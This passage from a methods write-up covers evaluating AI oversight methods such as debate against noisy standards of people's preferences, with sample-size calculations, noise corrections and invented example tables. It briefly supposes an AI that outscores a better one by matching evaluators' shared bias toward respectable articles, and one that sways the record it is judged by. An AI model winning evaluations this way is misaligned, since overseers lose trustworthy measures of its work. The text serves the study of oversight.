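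The method can also make the same mistakes as the record. If the AI and the file both give an old timetable, the AI may recommend the wrong trip and the participant may confirm it after reading the file. A method that shares enough of these mistakes can score above the ceiling. If it scores 94 percent when the ceiling is 90, the team should look for shared mistakes or use the control arm, which is never exposed to the method, to check whether the AI influenced the record.

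### How many judgments the comparison needs

The team needs about 470 independent judgments in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 70 and 78 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Nearly half of these are needed because the reference judgments contain mistakes. Without those mistakes, the same two methods would score 75 and 85 percent, and 250 judgments per arm would be enough. If 20 percent of the reference judgments were wrong, the methods would score 65 and 71 percent, and the team would need about 950 per arm.

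Each person can judge several pairs of trips, but her judgments are not independent. Some people are easier to advise than others, so ten judgments from one person contain less information than single judgments from ten people. The *intraclass correlation* measures this as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. With *m* judgments per person and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the team has to multiply the total number of judgments by

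1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

For ten judgments per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so 470 becomes about 900 judgments from 90 people in each arm. The table also shows what the reading would cost if each considered judgment took 20 minutes at $15 an hour:

| Judgments per person | People per arm | Judgments per arm | Cost of reading per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 470 | $2,350 |
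| 5 | 132 | 660 | $3,300 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | $4,500 |
| 20 | 69 | 1,380 | $6,900 |

Asking each person for more judgments means recruiting fewer people but takes more reading time, and ten considered judgments already take over three hours. The correlation of 0.1 is only a planning assumption. The pilot can give a rough estimate of it, though the Oxford and Ought project found it hard to separate real differences between people from noise even with a large dataset.

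The team can also make the standard more reliable by having each participant judge every pair three times and using the majority. If the mistakes are independent, this cuts the error rate from 10 to 2.8 percent. The team would then need about 300 cases per arm, but reading each file three times brings the total to 900 readings instead of 470. Asking most people once and retesting a random subset to estimate the ceiling usually takes less work.

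The subset has to be reasonably large. With 200 independent retests and 82 percent agreement, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 77 to 87 percent, which puts the ceiling anywhere from 87 to 93 percent. The share of the gap recovered is even less certain. With 470 independent judgments in each arm, the interval around the 40 percent runs from roughly 18 to 62 percent, even if the ceiling is exactly right. A study just large enough to show that a method works is too small to measure precisely how well it works, so the team should report this interval with the result.

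### Scoring the same cases against three standards

Correcting for noise can't tell the team whether it chose the right standard. Delayed judgments, proxy panels and hidden choices each have different weaknesses, so a team with enough money can score the same cases against all three. Pairs of articles suit this better than trips because they cost far less to try:

1. The participant reads short summaries of two articles and seals her choice of which to read in full.
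2. A proxy panel that has never seen her choices predicts which article she would choose.
3. The oversight method runs on other pairs, and the AI uses what it learned to pick an article for her.
4. She reads both articles, and a week later she says which one she would choose if she could read only one.

The team scores the AI's pick against all three answers. Making a sealed choice may affect what a participant says after reading, so half of the participants should skip it. The team can then compare the two groups' later judgments.

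Next, the team measures how often the standards agree with one another. For each standard it needs a retest, which for the panel means a second panel with different members. Suppose retest agreement is 82 percent for all three. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Pair of standards | Same article chosen | Expected if only noise separates them | Estimated agreement without noise |
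|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed judgment and hidden choice | 76 percent | 82 percent | 91 percent |
| Delayed judgment and panel | 68 percent | 82 percent | 78 percent |
| Hidden choice and panel | 68 percent | 82 percent | 78 percent |

The last column uses a correction that *Pixels over Symbols* describes, though its researchers chose not to apply it to their own results. It divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If participants choose each option about equally often, an agreement rate *a* corresponds to a correlation of 2*a* − 1. Agreement of 68 percent becomes 0.36, and each retest agreement becomes 0.64. Dividing 0.36 by 0.64 gives about 0.56, which converts back to 78 percent agreement. So the panel would still disagree with the participant in over a fifth of cases even if nobody made random mistakes.

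### Reading the scores together

The team then compares the methods under each standard. Each cell below gives the score for plain chat followed by the score for debate (also invented):

| Pattern | Delayed judgment | Panel | Hidden choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standards agree on most cases | 70, 78 | 69, 77 | 71, 79 |
| The standards disagree on cases but rank the methods alike | 70, 78 | 62, 67 | 68, 75 |
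| The standards rank the methods differently | 70, 78 | 62, 67 | 74, 69 |

If the standards agree on most cases, the choice among them hardly matters for decisions of this kind, and later experiments can use the cheapest.

If the standards disagree on individual cases but rank the methods alike, the team often can't say which article suited a particular participant, but it still has evidence that debate works better than plain chat. Irving and Askell make a similar argument in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They doubt that experiments on simple tasks can establish that a form of debate will find the truth when the debaters are advanced AIs. They are more hopeful about showing that one form is reliably better than another, because that result may be more likely to carry over. Their argument is about generalizing from simple tasks to advanced AI, but it also applies to generalizing from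 an imperfect standard to what people want.

A noisy standard can still show which of two methods is better, as long as it is wrong less than half the time and its mistakes are unrelated to which method the AI used. Such mistakes shrink the gap between the methods' scores, as they do with a proxy panel, so the study must be larger to detect it. For example, a panel that misjudges a quarter of the participants would turn true scores of 75 and 85 percent into 62.5 and 67.5 percent, and detecting that difference takes about 1,400 independent judgments per arm.

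If the standards rank the methods differently, the team should first check whether the reversal could be due to chance. With 470 independent judgments per arm, the difference between two methods has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. If debate led by 3 points on one standard and trailed by 2 on another, chance would be enough to explain the reversal. In the table, debate leads by 8 points on delayed judgments and trails by 5 on hidden choices, and that 13-point swing is too large to be due to chance.

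One possible explanation is that the debates on the other pairs changed what participants look for in an article, since they sealed their hidden choices before the method ran and gave their delayed judgments afterwards. Another is that reading the articles taught them something the summaries left out, and the AI had anticipated it. The team can ask participants whose hidden choice and delayed judgment differ what changed their minds, and compare their answers with those of a control group that read the same articles without any debates. If the reversal remains unexplained, the result depends on which kind of considered preference matters most, and the team should report that debate did better by one standard and worse by another.

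### A bias that all the standards share

The argument for relative results fails if the standards make mistakes that favour one of the methods. Suppose that in 20 of 100 cases the participant, the panel and the participant's later self all pick the article that sounds more respectable, although she would get more out of the other one. One AI always picks the respectable article in those 20 cases and is right in 65 of the other 80. A second AI is right in 15 of the 20 and 60 of the 80:

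| | Right choices out of 100 | Score on all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| AI that favours respectable articles | 65 | 85 |
| AI that looks past respectability | 75 | 65 |

The worse AI wins by 20 points on every standard. If people make the same mistake every time, retests won't reveal it, and the standards will agree because they share it.

Irving and Askell worry most about this kind of error, in which an experiment passes a method that doesn't work. They suggest identifying good judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges or of people who had more time. But they add that experimenters would need a separate source of truth to know whether such a filter works. Comparing standards also requires a separate source of truth.

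Agreement between standards is better evidence when they have less in common. Three panels that read the same briefing can all be misled by one sentence in it. A hidden choice, a panel of friends and a judgment made after reading both articles share fewer sources of error, though a wish to look respectable may still affect all three.

The team can also test for a particular bias it suspects. It could show half of the participants the two articles with their publications' names, and the other half the same articles without the names. If the respectable article loses much of its support without its publication's name, and the winning AI loses its lead, that AI probably scored well against the standards because it followed people's respect for the name. Some participants may have good reason to trust a well-known publication, so the team should also ask whether they want the name to count.

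The arm with assigned preferences offers another check. If an AI wins when participants report their own preferences but loses when preferences are assigned, the standards may share a bias in its favour, or the AI may be better at helping people who haven't yet decided what they want.
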